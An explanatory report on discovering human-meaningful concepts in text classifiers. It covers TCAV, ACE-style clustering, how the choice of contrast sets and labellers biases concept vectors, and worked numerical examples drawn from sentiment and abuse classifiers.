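# Discovering human-meaningful concepts in text classifiers without hand-labelled examples

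## What happens inside a text classifier, and what counts as a concept

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Such models sort news by topic, filter spam and tell favourable product reviews from hostile ones. Many are neural networks built on a pretrained language model such as BERT. They are accurate but hard to inspect, because they turn the text into long lists of numbers before producing a label. Concept-based explanation tries to describe those numbers through ideas a person would recognise, such as "occupations" or "complaints about the plot". Early work required people to pick the ideas in advance and collect examples of each. Later methods search for the ideas automatically, and a person or a second model then interprets the results.

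### From a review to a label

Researchers often train classifiers to label film reviews as positive or negative using the IMDB dataset, which holds 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them positive. Suppose one of these classifiers receives this review: "The plot drags, the jokes fall flat, and only the lead actor is any good."

The software first splits the review into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An encoder, usually the pretrained language model, then converts each token into a vector, layer by layer. These vectors are the model's activations. The encoder mixes information across positions, so the activation for "flat" depends on the nearby "jokes" and would differ in a sentence about tyres. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses the example of a news-topic classifier in which each activation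 has 768 dimensions.

A label belongs to the whole review, so the model needs one vector for the whole. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, describe the usual arrangement. A pooling layer averages the token activations (or takes the maximum in each dimension), or an attention layer computes a weighted average with learned weights. BERT-style classifiers have a third option, the activation of a special marker placed at the start of the text. The result is a document vector *v*, which goes to the classification head, a small network that produces a probability for each class. In Shi and colleagues' version the head computes

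y = softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · v + b₁) + b₂),

where the W and b terms are learned parameters, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to one.

To explain the model, it helps to cut it in two and write f(x) = c(h(x)), where x is the review, h is everything up to a chosen layer, h(x) is the activation at that layer, and c is everything after it. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) uses this notation for a film-review classifier built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The analyst chooses where to cut, and the cut need not fall between encoder and head. Jourdan and colleagues needed activations with no negative entries, so they added a ReLU inside the head and cut there. A method looks for concepts in the values of h(x), and any claim that those concepts matter to the prediction is a claim about c.

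### Why scores for single words are a thin explanation

Attribution, the more familiar way to explain a classifier, gives every word in the input a score. Occlusion, for instance, removes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. In the review above, "drags" and "flat" would ideally score high for the negative class.

Such scores are local, meaning that they explain the classifier's decision on one review and do not show what it does with the other 49,999. They also locate the influential words without identifying what the model picked up from them. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) summarises this objection as "where" against "what". *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) adds that a word has several facets, which cannot be told apart without context. A high score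 on "long" could reflect "a long-awaited sequel" or "an hour too long".

Adding up scores across many texts can overcome this locality. Shi and colleagues summed attention weights over a training corpus and ranked the words that mattered most for each predicted class. For positive IMDB reviews, the top words were "8", "7", "excellent", "loved" and "9". Many reviewers write out their rating, such as 8 out of 10, so the classifier had partly learned to pick up the score from the text. This is a useful discovery, but the list is still flat. In their news classifier, the twenty strongest words for the Sports class include "basketball", "nba" and "golf", with "coach", "player" and "manager" scattered among them. The ranking doesn't show that the last three words refer to people with a role in sport, so readers have to group the words themselves and may group them differently.

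Some evidence from image classifiers suggests that people struggle with feature scores even in simple cases. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) describe an experiment with 50 participants and two image classifiers, one of which relied on the pictured object and the other on a caption printed in the picture. Only 52% of participants could tell which classifier relied on which from heat maps of important pixels, but almost all could when given scores for the two concepts. The comparison somewhat favours concepts because the experimenters already knew which two were relevant and had defined both, whereas a discovery method has to find them.

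### Three forms of a concept

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, acknowledge that "concept" is hard to define precisely, and use the word for any unit of explanation that people understand better than single pixels or characters. More formal definitions have followed. Li and colleagues treat each concept as a "virtual neuron", a function that takes an activation and returns a number, which is positive when the concept is active. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that assigns each input a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), which a method estimates from the activation. Both definitions include functions that no person could name. In text classifiers the function usually takes one of three forms.

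A concept can be a **direction**, represented by a vector *v* in activation space. A text's score is the inner product v · h(x), where h(x) is its activation, and the score grows as the activation points further along *v*. Analysts can fit *v* to labelled examples, or an algorithm can propose a whole set of vectors. Several directions can be active in one review to different degrees, which suits a review that faults the plot and praises the acting. This approach assumes that the model encodes ideas along straight lines.

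A concept can be a **cluster**, meaning a group of activations that lie close together. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) loosely defines a concept as a group of words made meaningful by a linguistic relation among them, which may be semantic (names of ice-hockey teams), morphological (first-person singular verbs) or merely lexical (words that begin with "anti"). In that paper, a cluster is only a candidate until human annotators find such a relation. If they find one, the cluster becomes a discovered concept, and otherwise it is "uninterpretable". This report uses "discovered concept" for any cluster the algorithm proposes, even before its meaning is established.

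**A learned attention unit.** Shi and colleagues build concepts into the classifier's attention layer. Unit *k* has its own learned vector g_k, and the weight it gives to token *t* is

α_{k,t} = exp(g_k · h_t) / Σ_τ exp(g_k · h_τ),

where h_t is the activation of token *t* and the sum runs over all tokens in the text. The unit then passes on the weighted average of the activations. Since g_k · h_t measures similarity, Shi and colleagues regard g_k as the centre of a cluster, and the unit therefore has something of both other forms. One difference follows from the formula. The weights sum to one in every text, so a unit for "occupations" must put its weight somewhere even when a review mentions no occupation at all.

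The network Shi and colleagues trained sorted the sports words, though not quite as a person might have. One unit grouped "coach" and "manager" with "commissioner", "trainer" and "referee", while another grouped "player" with "quarterback", "striker" and "pitcher". The paper's introduction had given "player" and "coach" as an obvious pair. Separating people who play from people who run things is just as sensible, and it shows that a discovered concept can be clear without matching the one an analyst had in mind.

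None of the three forms specifies how much text should count as one example of a concept. Image methods can use visible regions of a picture, but text has no equally obvious unit, so researchers have to choose one. Kerrigan and colleagues use single tokens and display a few neighbouring tokens for context. Some participants in their pilot study found these snippets too short to tell what a feature represented. Jourdan and colleagues prefer clauses, sentences of at least six words, or entire reviews, because they consider one or two words too unfocused to explain anything. Longer excerpts provide more context but are more likely to mix several ideas.

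### Explaining a finished classifier or building one that explains itself

The attention units belong to a self-explaining model, a classifier that Shi and colleagues designed so that its predictions pass through concepts. A post-hoc method instead explains a finished classifier without changing it. Either approach can use concepts that people specify or concepts that an algorithm discovers.

Self-explaining models are attractive because their predictions go through the concepts by design. How much this guarantees depends on what the head receives. Kůr and colleagues distinguish models whose head receives a single number per concept from models whose head receives a vector per concept. Shi and colleagues' network is of the second kind. A vector can carry predictive information beyond the degree to which the concept is present, so a reader shown only that degree may be missing information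 that the head receives.

Self-explaining designs also have a practical drawback. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, points out that they replace the original head with a newly trained one, so the model being explained is no longer the model in use. This nearly rules them out for a company that must account for decisions its classifier has already made. Post-hoc methods avoid this problem and are quick to rerun. Jourdan and colleagues report that changing the number of concepts takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. However, their method requires a layer with non-negative activations, so it cannot be used on every finished classifier without modification.

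### The four steps of post-hoc discovery

Post-hoc discovery methods use very different mathematics but follow much the same outline. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source software library for explaining language models, sets out four steps. Jourdan and colleagues' work on film reviews can illustrate each.

1. **Extract activations.** The analyst splits the model into h and c and runs a set of texts through h. For classifiers, Poché and colleagues recommend the activation of the start-of-text marker. Jourdan and colleagues used excerpts from reviews that the classifier had placed in one class, and stacked the activations into a matrix A with one row per excerpt.
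2. **Build a concept space.** An algorithm looks for recurring patterns in the activations. Jourdan and colleagues approximated A by a product UWᵀ in which no entry is negative. Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U records how strongly each concept is present in one excerpt.
3. **Interpret the dimensions.** Someone, or a language model, inspects the texts that score highest on a concept and gives it a name. Jourdan and colleagues removed words one by one to see which of them a concept depended on, and then chose names by hand. Their three most important concepts for the negative class were "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie".
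4. **Estimate importance.** The analyst measures how much each concept contributes to the predictions. Jourdan and colleagues masked the entries of U at random, fed the altered activations to c, and measured how much of the variation in the output was due to each concept. If masking a concept barely moves the output, the classifier makes little use of it.

"The worst movie" nearly restates the label, so a reader learns little from it about why the classifier rates a film negatively. The cause of such a poor result is hard to identify. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that an uninterpretable concept may come from a bad model, a bad concept space or a bad interpretation, and that no method can yet determine which.

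The second step also changes what the fourth one measures. Activations rebuilt from concepts are only approximations, so the importance scores describe a reconstructed classifier, which Kůr and colleagues write (in the notation used here) as f_A(x) = c(D(E(h(x)))). The encoder E turns an activation into concept scores and the decoder D turns the scores back into an activation. Kůr and colleagues prove that the gap between the two classifiers has a limit:

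RMSE(f, f_A) ≤ L · RMSE(h, D∘E∘h).

RMSE is the root mean squared difference over a set of inputs, and L is the largest factor by which c can magnify a change in the activation. Good reconstruction therefore guarantees similar predictions, although the guarantee is weak when L is large. The guarantee applies to the concepts as a set and does not ensure that any one of them is meaningful.

### Three demands, and two questions

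Ghorbani and colleagues, who developed an early discovery method for image classifiers called ACE, proposed three requirements for a good concept. They offered these as a starting point and did not claim that the list was complete.

- **Meaningful.** An example of the concept makes sense on its own, and different people attach similar meanings to it. A single pixel fails this test, and so would most single tokens.
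- **Coherent.** Examples of the concept resemble each other and differ from examples of other concepts.
- **Important.** The presence of the concept is necessary for the correct prediction of the class.

The first two requirements carry over to text fairly easily, but the third is too strict as worded. Many negative reviews never mention the plot, so "complaints about the plot" is not necessary for a negative label, but a classifier may still rely on it heavily when it occurs. In practice, researchers use weaker criteria. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves score a concept by how often a small push in its direction raises the class score, and Jourdan and colleagues score it by its share of the variation in the output.

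Whether a concept is meaningful and coherent depends on whether people understand it, while its importance depends on whether the classifier uses it, so the two have to be tested separately. In a second experiment, Jourdan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict only whether a beer review's overall rating was favourable. They then searched its discovered concepts for those that best matched passages human annotators had marked as being about appearance, aroma, palate or taste. The matches beat those of earlier methods, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, out of 100) of 47 when they extracted 20 concepts. As they note, the test does not measure how much the classifier relies on those concepts, so a concept could match "aroma" perfectly and have no effect on the predicted rating.

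The opposite case, a concept that the model uses but people cannot understand, is harder to demonstrate because nobody can describe such a concept. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* acknowledges that the model may have learned relations between words that people cannot understand. If a classifier depends on one of these, a list of only the readable concepts will omit part of what drives its predictions. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that concepts from existing automatic methods often don't match how the model actually makes decisions. Li and colleagues therefore measure readability and faithfulness separately. They estimate readability by how similar in meaning a concept's most strongly activating words are, and faithfulness by how much the output changes when they disturb the concept in the activation.

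Poché and colleagues connect the two questions through prediction. A person can simulate the classifier if they can predict which concepts will be active for a review, and then predict the label from those concepts. People must understand the concepts to make the first prediction, and the second works only if the classifier uses them. Names such as "dull plot" and "weak acting" may make the concepts understandable, but showing that the classifier uses them requires testing what happens to the label when those concepts change.

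## Concepts defined by hand-labelled examples, and the bias they bring

The most direct way to test whether a classifier uses a concept is to choose the concept first. An analyst collects texts that express it, finds the matching direction in activation space, and checks whether the class score rises along that direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. All their experiments used images, for instance to test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". The method operates on activations, so it can be applied to text with little change.

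### How TCAV works

Suppose an analyst suspects that the film-review classifier relies on complaints about the plot when it labels a review negative. She gathers a concept set of perhaps a hundred sentences that complain about a plot, and a contrast set of random sentences from other reviews. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept to show that a network associated dumbbells with arms.

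She runs both sets through h, the part of the model up to the chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. This second classifier is only a measuring tool and never sees the labels "positive" and "negative". It places a flat boundary in activation space,

w · h(x) + b = 0,

with most of the concept examples on the positive side. The weight vector w is the boundary's normal, meaning that it stands perpendicular to the boundary, and it points towards the concept examples. Dividing w by its length gives the concept vector v.

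The next step tests the film-review classifier itself. For each review x, the analyst computes how fast the score of class k changes as the activation moves towards the concept:

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [c_k(h(x) + εv) − c_k(h(x))] / ε = ∇c_k(h(x)) · v.

Here c_k is the part of the model from the cut to the pre-softmax score for class k. This quantity is a directional derivative. It is positive when moving the activation slightly towards "complaints about the plot", without changing the words of the review, would raise the score for the negative class.

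Finally, the analyst takes all the reviews X_k that carry the label k and reports the share with a positive derivative:

TCAV score = |{x in X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|.

In a constructed example with two-dimensional activations (a₁, a₂), the linear classifier's boundary is 3a₁ + 4a₂ = 2. Its normal (3, 4) has length 5, so the unit normal is v = (0.6, 0.8). The negative score is 2·ReLU(a₁) − ReLU(a₂). The first entry of its gradient is 2 where a₁ is positive and 0 where a₁ is negative, and the second is −1 where a₂ is positive and 0 where a₂ is negative.

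| Negative review | Activation | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| B | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| C | (−1, 2) | (0, −1) | −0.8 |
| D | (3, −2) | (2, 0) | 1.2 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Review B counts as much as review A, although its derivative is only a third as large. If everything after the cut were linear, the gradient would be the same for every review and the score could only be 0 or 1.

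Any two sets of texts produce a vector and therefore a score, even if both sets are random. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues retrain the linear classifier, typically 500 times, with a new random contrast set each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a threshold tightened for multiple tests. Later studies compare the scores with those of vectors trained on random examples. This baseline is safer because random concepts do not always average 0.5. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) found that random concepts averaged 0.5 for one abuse classifier and 0.7 for two others.

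A concept that passes the test has a stable effect, but the effect may be small. With 500 runs that vary by about 0.1, an average of 0.52 is enough to pass. The test also does not show whether the vector represents the idea it is named after. That depends on several decisions people make.

### Choosing the concept and its examples

TCAV can test only concepts that someone thinks of. The film-review classifier that Shi and colleagues trained had partly learned to pick up written-out ratings such as "8". An analyst who listed cinematic ideas such as plot, acting and music would probably never have tested for ratings.

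Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, warn that concept data suggested by people might encode confirmation bias. An analyst who expects plot complaints to matter will test that concept, may well get a high score, and then has little reason to look further. Shi and colleagues likewise write that hand-labelling is laborious and can introduce human bias. Both papers use this to argue for automatic discovery, but neither measures the bias. Other researchers have measured parts of it, often with images.

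One source of bias is the choice of examples, because a concept vector captures whatever its examples have in common, whether intended or not. Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" vector from photographs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which the researchers connect with the suits and ties a CEO may wear. Similarly, a vector for plot complaints built only from reviews of horror films could also capture horror.

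In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the source of the examples matters for images. They built vectors for the same 32 concepts in one scene classifier from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Within its own collection, each vector usually separated images that contained the concept from those that didn't. The average area under the ROC curve (1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing) was 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). For "rock" it was −0.02. The researchers suspect that this is because the collections differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

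Low similarity does not prove that the explanations differ, since many directions can separate the same two groups when activations have hundreds of dimensions. But the explanations also changed with the dataset when Ramaswamy and colleagues used a simpler method that predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels. For the same classifier, the main concepts behind "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore advise taking examples from data that resemble the classifier's training data. For the film-review classifier, that means taking plot complaints from ordinary film reviews rather than from, say, literary criticism.

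### What the examples are contrasted with

The contrast set receives less attention than the concept set, but it has just as much influence on the vector. The following example is constructed. An analyst wants a "profanity" vector for a classifier that flags abusive posts. She collects a hundred posts with swear words from a forum where everyone writes in one dialect. Her contrast set consists of random posts from the wider web, nearly all in the standard variety. Suppose one dimension of the activation tracks profanity and a second tracks dialect, and that the two sets differ on average by 1 along the first and by 3 along the second. If the activations spread equally in all directions, the linear classifier's normal follows the difference between the averages:

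v = (1, 3) / √10 ≈ (0.32, 0.95).

The analyst calls this vector "profanity", but a polite post in the dialect, at (0, 3), scores 2.85 on it, while a profane post in the standard variety, at (1, 0), scores only 0.32. Suppose that the classifier's abusive score rises with use of the dialect and is unaffected by swearing, so that its gradient is (0, 1) for every post. The derivative is then 0.95 everywhere and the TCAV score is 1. The analyst reports that the classifier relies on profanity, when it actually discriminates against speakers of the dialect. The significance test does not detect this error, because every fresh batch of random posts has the same imbalance. Polite posts in the same dialect would have made a better contrast set, because v would then have been (1, 0) and the derivative zero.

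Kim and colleagues make such deliberate contrasts with relative concept vectors. To isolate stripes, for instance, they train a vector to distinguish striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. This gives the analyst more control, but the analyst must also justify the choice of contrasting textures.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of the contrast set in a real application, an image classifier for the skin cancer melanoma. Nicolson and colleagues tested clinical concepts such as "irregular vascular structures", using 70 images per concept from a dataset labelled by experts. The linear classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy with random images as the contrast set, and 60–75% with images in which the experts had marked the feature as absent. With the second contrast set, however, the vector for regular vascular structures resembled the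 one for irregular vascular structures more than any other, although the two are opposites. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared contrast set caused this. They conclude that neither set of vectors can produce meaningful TCAV scores.

The scores had looked convincing because many were consistent across layers and irregular features scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. An analyst who checked only whether the results made medical sense would have accepted them. The study shows how easily TCAV could reinforce confirmation bias, although it was not designed to measure that bias.

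In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) first trained linear classifiers in the usual way, to separate concept examples from random texts. The choice of random texts affected the results so strongly that they were not reproducible. The researchers then dropped the random texts and used the average activation of a few concept examples as the vector. This made the results more stable, but the average also contains everything that the examples share with ordinary tweets.

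### Who does the labelling

Someone also has to decide which texts belong in the concept set. Most readers would agree on whether a sentence mentions the plot, but they often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) grouped US raters into three pools by self-described identity and had each pool label the same comments, many of which referred to those identity groups. Raters' identity was a statistically significant factor in how they labelled identity-related toxicity.

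Two online studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) also link the ratings to participants' beliefs. More conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. If an analyst built a "toxic language" concept from these participants' labels, the set would contain too much African American English. The constructed dialect example could therefore occur even if the analyst sampled carefully.

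Both studies examined labels on text rather than concept vectors, so they don't directly show that biased labels lead to biased vectors. The inference is a small one, because analysts can take concept examples straight from labelled datasets. For example, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko drew their "generic hate" examples from the hateful class of an existing Twitter dataset.

### Reading the score

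A high score can mislead even when the examples are good and the labels undisputed. Nicolson and colleagues generated images of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained a classifier to recognise striped triangles. The task requires only shape and texture, yet "red" received a high TCAV score. The classifier correctly labelled all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used colour. Correct labels can't rule out that redness raised the classifier's score for striped triangles without changing any label. They attribute the high TCAV score to entanglement, meaning that the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had become similar because the two occurred together in the training data. In film reviews, complaints about the plot may often accompany complaints about the length, so a high score for one could be partly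 due to the other.

The score also depends on the layer. In the same kind of synthetic images, the shape "cross" appeared to raise a class score in one layer and lower it in the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues prove that vectors in two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the function between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step along the vector. This condition is unusual. In practice, layers disagreed completely on only 2.1% of the scores they computed for a standard photograph classifier and 5.5% for the synthetic images, but disagreed substantially on 14% and 23%. An analyst who reports a single layer may therefore, knowingly or not, report the one that gives the expected answer. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors for several layers.

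### TCAV on abusive-language classifiers

Many of these choices come up in the two papers in which Nejadgholi and her colleagues apply TCAV to text. In the 2022 paper, they examine whether abuse classifiers from before the COVID-19 pandemic would recognise the anti-Asian racism that came with it. They distinguish explicit abuse, which contains profanity, insults or rudeness, from implicit abuse, which a reader recognises only with some knowledge of the pandemic. One of their implicit examples is "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus".

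They defined each concept with 100 hand-picked tweets and computed 1,000 vectors from these, each the average activation of five randomly chosen examples. They used 2,000 random tweets as inputs, whereas the original method uses only texts of the class in question. The table gives the average TCAV scores for the abusive class in three classifiers built on RoBERTa.

| Training data | Explicit anti-Asian abuse | Implicit, examples from first dataset | Implicit, examples from second dataset | Generic hate |
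|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, pre-pandemic | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| General tweets, pre-pandemic | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Pandemic tweets about East Asia | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The two older classifiers were sensitive to explicit abuse but not to implicit abuse, which matches their performance. Their F1 scores (out of 1) were 0.69 and 0.65 on a test set of mostly explicit abuse, but only 0.27 and 0.29 on one of mostly implicit abuse.

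The two "implicit" columns differ only in where the examples came from, but the Wikipedia classifier's score changes from 0.00 to 0.32. Neither score differs significantly from the random baseline, so the conclusion does not change. Still, the difference is a small example in text of the dependence on datasets that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in images.

The zeros need careful interpretation too, because in this version of TCAV a zero may reflect a real effect in the opposite direction. A concept made of random tweets also scored 0.00 for every classifier, which Nejadgholi and colleagues interpreted as no association with abuse. By the formula, however, zero means that moving towards the concept raised the abusive score for practically none of the inputs, whereas a direction with no systematic effect should raise it for about half. The likely reason is that an average of random, mostly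 harmless tweets points towards harmless text. The researchers list other causes of a zero, such as a concept missing from the training data or examples that have too little in common.

In their 2023 paper, Nejadgholi and colleagues tested whether abuse classifiers treat negative emotion words about a protected group as sufficient evidence of abuse. Sentences with such wording are often abusive, but a classifier that relies on it alone will also flag people who object to the abuse. They compared three public classifiers, which they call Civil, Jigsaw and TweetEval after the training data. They created concept examples by filling the template "[group] are [emotion word]" with seven protected groups and several hundred words for disgust and anger. Here they returned to linear classifiers and used random tweets as the contrast set.

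A TCAV score of 1 shows only that the concept always pushes the prediction in one direction, so they added a second measure that includes size:

TCAV magnitude = (sum of all positive S(x)) / |X|,

where X is the set of input texts. For reviews A to D above, it would be (1.2 + 0.4 + 1.2) / 4 = 0.7.

As an independent check, the researchers took 140 hateful and 140 non-hateful sentences from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech classifiers. All 280 sentences contain the concept, so a classifier that over-relies on it can't tell the hateful ones from the rest. They measured accuracy at every decision threshold and converted the result into a score, where higher means more over-reliance.

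| Classifier | TCAV score | TCAV magnitude | Over-reliance on HateCheck sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Jigsaw | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| TweetEval | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The ordinary score does not separate Jigsaw from TweetEval, but TweetEval is the worst of the three by magnitude, as it is on the HateCheck sentences. With only three classifiers, this is modest support. In a second experiment, on negative emotion words applied to unprotected groups, the magnitudes agree with the challenge set less closely than the researchers suggest. For anger, Civil and TweetEval scored almost the same on the challenge set (0.35 and 0.36), but their magnitudes were far apart (0.02 and 0.17).

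Two features of the design may contribute to such mismatches. First, the concept examples are short sentences from a template while the contrast set is real tweets, so the vector may partly encode the template. Second, magnitude depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Multiplying all class scores by ten would leave every label unchanged but make the magnitude ten times larger. Nejadgholi and colleagues warn against treating their metrics as absolute scores and intend them for comparing classifiers, but differences in scale can distort those comparisons too.

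### The case for choosing concepts by hand

Despite these problems, hand-labelling lets people test a hypothesis they have stated in advance, which automatic discovery does not. In the 2022 study, a concept made of harmless tweets about COVID-19 scored 0.00 for all the classifiers. That result would directly answer a moderator who feared that a classifier would treat any mention of the pandemic as abuse. A discovery algorithm might never have proposed that concept.

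Stating a hypothesis also lets experts use what they know. Kim and colleagues used the signs that doctors look for to test a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal images. For the mild grade, one sign scored high even though it indicates a more serious stage, and the classifier often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

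The 2022 study also used its concept to repair a classifier. The researchers mixed each new tweet with known examples of explicit abuse and recomputed the TCAV score, which drops if the new tweet is not explicit. They then added the 3,000 least explicit pandemic tweets to the Wikipedia classifier's training data. This raised the classifier's F1 score on mostly implicit abuse from 0.27 to 0.61, while its score on Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.82. Adding all 16,000 pandemic tweets raised the score on mostly implicit abuse less, to 0.58, and lowered the score on Wikipedia comments to 0.78. The "explicit abuse" vector was therefore accurate enough to select useful training data, though it may also have encoded other things.

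The choices behind a hand-labelled concept can also be inspected. Kim and colleagues suggest sorting other inputs by a concept vector to reveal biases in its examples, which is how they found the pinstripes. Nicolson and colleagues could work out what was wrong with the melanoma vectors because they knew which concepts were supposed to be opposites and which contrast set each vector had used. An analyst of the film-review classifier could publish the score with the hundred plot complaints, the contrast set and the layer behind it, and a sceptic could replace any of these three and rerun the test. When an algorithm proposes the concepts, people use their judgement later, when they name them.

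## Finding concepts by clustering activations

ACE (automatic concept-based explanation), an image method by Ghorbani and colleagues, removes the need to collect concept examples by hand. It cuts the images of one class into pieces, groups those with similar activations, and gives each group a TCAV score. Methods for text keep the clustering step but need a replacement for the image pieces.

### How ACE works on images

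For each class, Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 pictures and cut each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the segments ranged from patches of texture to whole objects. They enlarged every segment to the size of a full picture and ran it through the classifier. The k-means clustering algorithm then grouped the segments by the distance between their activations. They discarded segments far from the centre of their group and used the rest of each group as a concept set for TCAV.

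In an intruder test, thirty people had to pick the one image of six that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for discovered concepts and 97% of the time for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. They also preferred four segments of one concept to four random segments of the same class in 96% of cases. They agreed less on what the segments had in common. When asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

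ACE also found concepts that an analyst might not have thought to test. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then checked 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

These results depend on distances between an image classifier's activations matching what people see as similar, and on people being able to recognise a segment, such as a wheel, on its own. Either condition may not hold for text.

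### What replaces a segment in text

The film review in the first section, "The plot drags, the jokes fall flat, and only the lead actor is any good", has 15 words and can be divided in several ways.

| Unit | Number in the review | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 15 | "flat" | The reader cannot see what the word refers to |
| Phrase of 2–5 words | 50 | "jokes fall flat" | Most candidates are arbitrary, such as "flat, and only the" |
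| Clause | 3 | "the jokes fall flat" | Software must find the boundaries, and can get them wrong |
| Sentence | 1 | the whole review | Complaints and praise share one vector |

The analyst must also decide whether to run each unit through the classifier alone, as ACE does with segments. The text methods in this section instead run the whole sentence through the model and collect the activation at each word. This preserves the context, but the activation for "flat" may then also carry information about the plot or the tone of the whole review. As a result, two words may share a cluster for reasons that can't be seen from the words alone.

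These methods usually cluster the activations of individual words, partly because words are easy to count and display. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a classifier may also learn concepts that span phrases, which their word-level clusters cannot capture.

An earlier paper, *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2018), clusters phrases in networks whose filters read a fixed number of neighbouring words at a time, so the phrase is the model's own unit. For one filter in a classifier of Yelp reviews, clustering separated phrases made of a determiner, an intensifying adverb and a positive word from phrases that begin with words like "go wrong". BERT-style models have no such fixed window, so an analyst has to consider every possible phrase. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent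 Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) report the preliminary result that they found many more phrases of two to five words in the clusters of a sentiment classifier once they used an algorithm that could handle the larger number of vectors.

### Two clustering algorithms and five vectors

**K-means** starts with K provisional centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average (the centroid) of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between each vector and its centroid.

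**Agglomerative clustering** works from the bottom up. Every vector starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm merges two clusters at a time until K remain. Most of the text studies choose the pair by Ward's criterion, which picks the merger that adds least to the same total squared distance. For clusters A and B with centroids μ_A and μ_B, the increase is

cost(A, B) = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) · ‖μ_A − μ_B‖².

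The record of mergers forms a tree, so an analyst can also see which clusters would merge next.

To see how the algorithms handle an ambiguous case, suppose that the activation has two dimensions, one that tracks talk about the plot and another that tracks talk about the acting.

| Word | Activation |
|---|---|
| "plot" | (1, 0) |
| "storyline" | (0.9, 0.1) |
| "acting" | (0, 1) |
| "cast" | (0.1, 0.9) |
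| "dull", in a review that finds both dull | (0.5, 0.5) |

The first two words have the centroid (0.95, 0.05) and the next two have (0.05, 0.95). The squared distance from "dull" to either centroid is 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405. With K = 2, k-means must still put "dull" in one cluster, so it breaks the tie with an arbitrary rule, such as taking the lower-numbered cluster. If "dull" joins the plot words, their centroid moves to (0.8, 0.2) and the squared distance from "dull" to it falls to 0.18, which makes the word look as if it belongs there. Agglomerative clustering faces the same tie, since adding "dull" to either pair raises the within-cluster sum of squared distances by 0.27.

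This is the problem of **hard assignment**. If the two concepts were directions instead of clusters, "dull" would score 0.5 on each, which describes the word accurately. Hard clustering puts each word in only one cluster, so the link with acting is lost.

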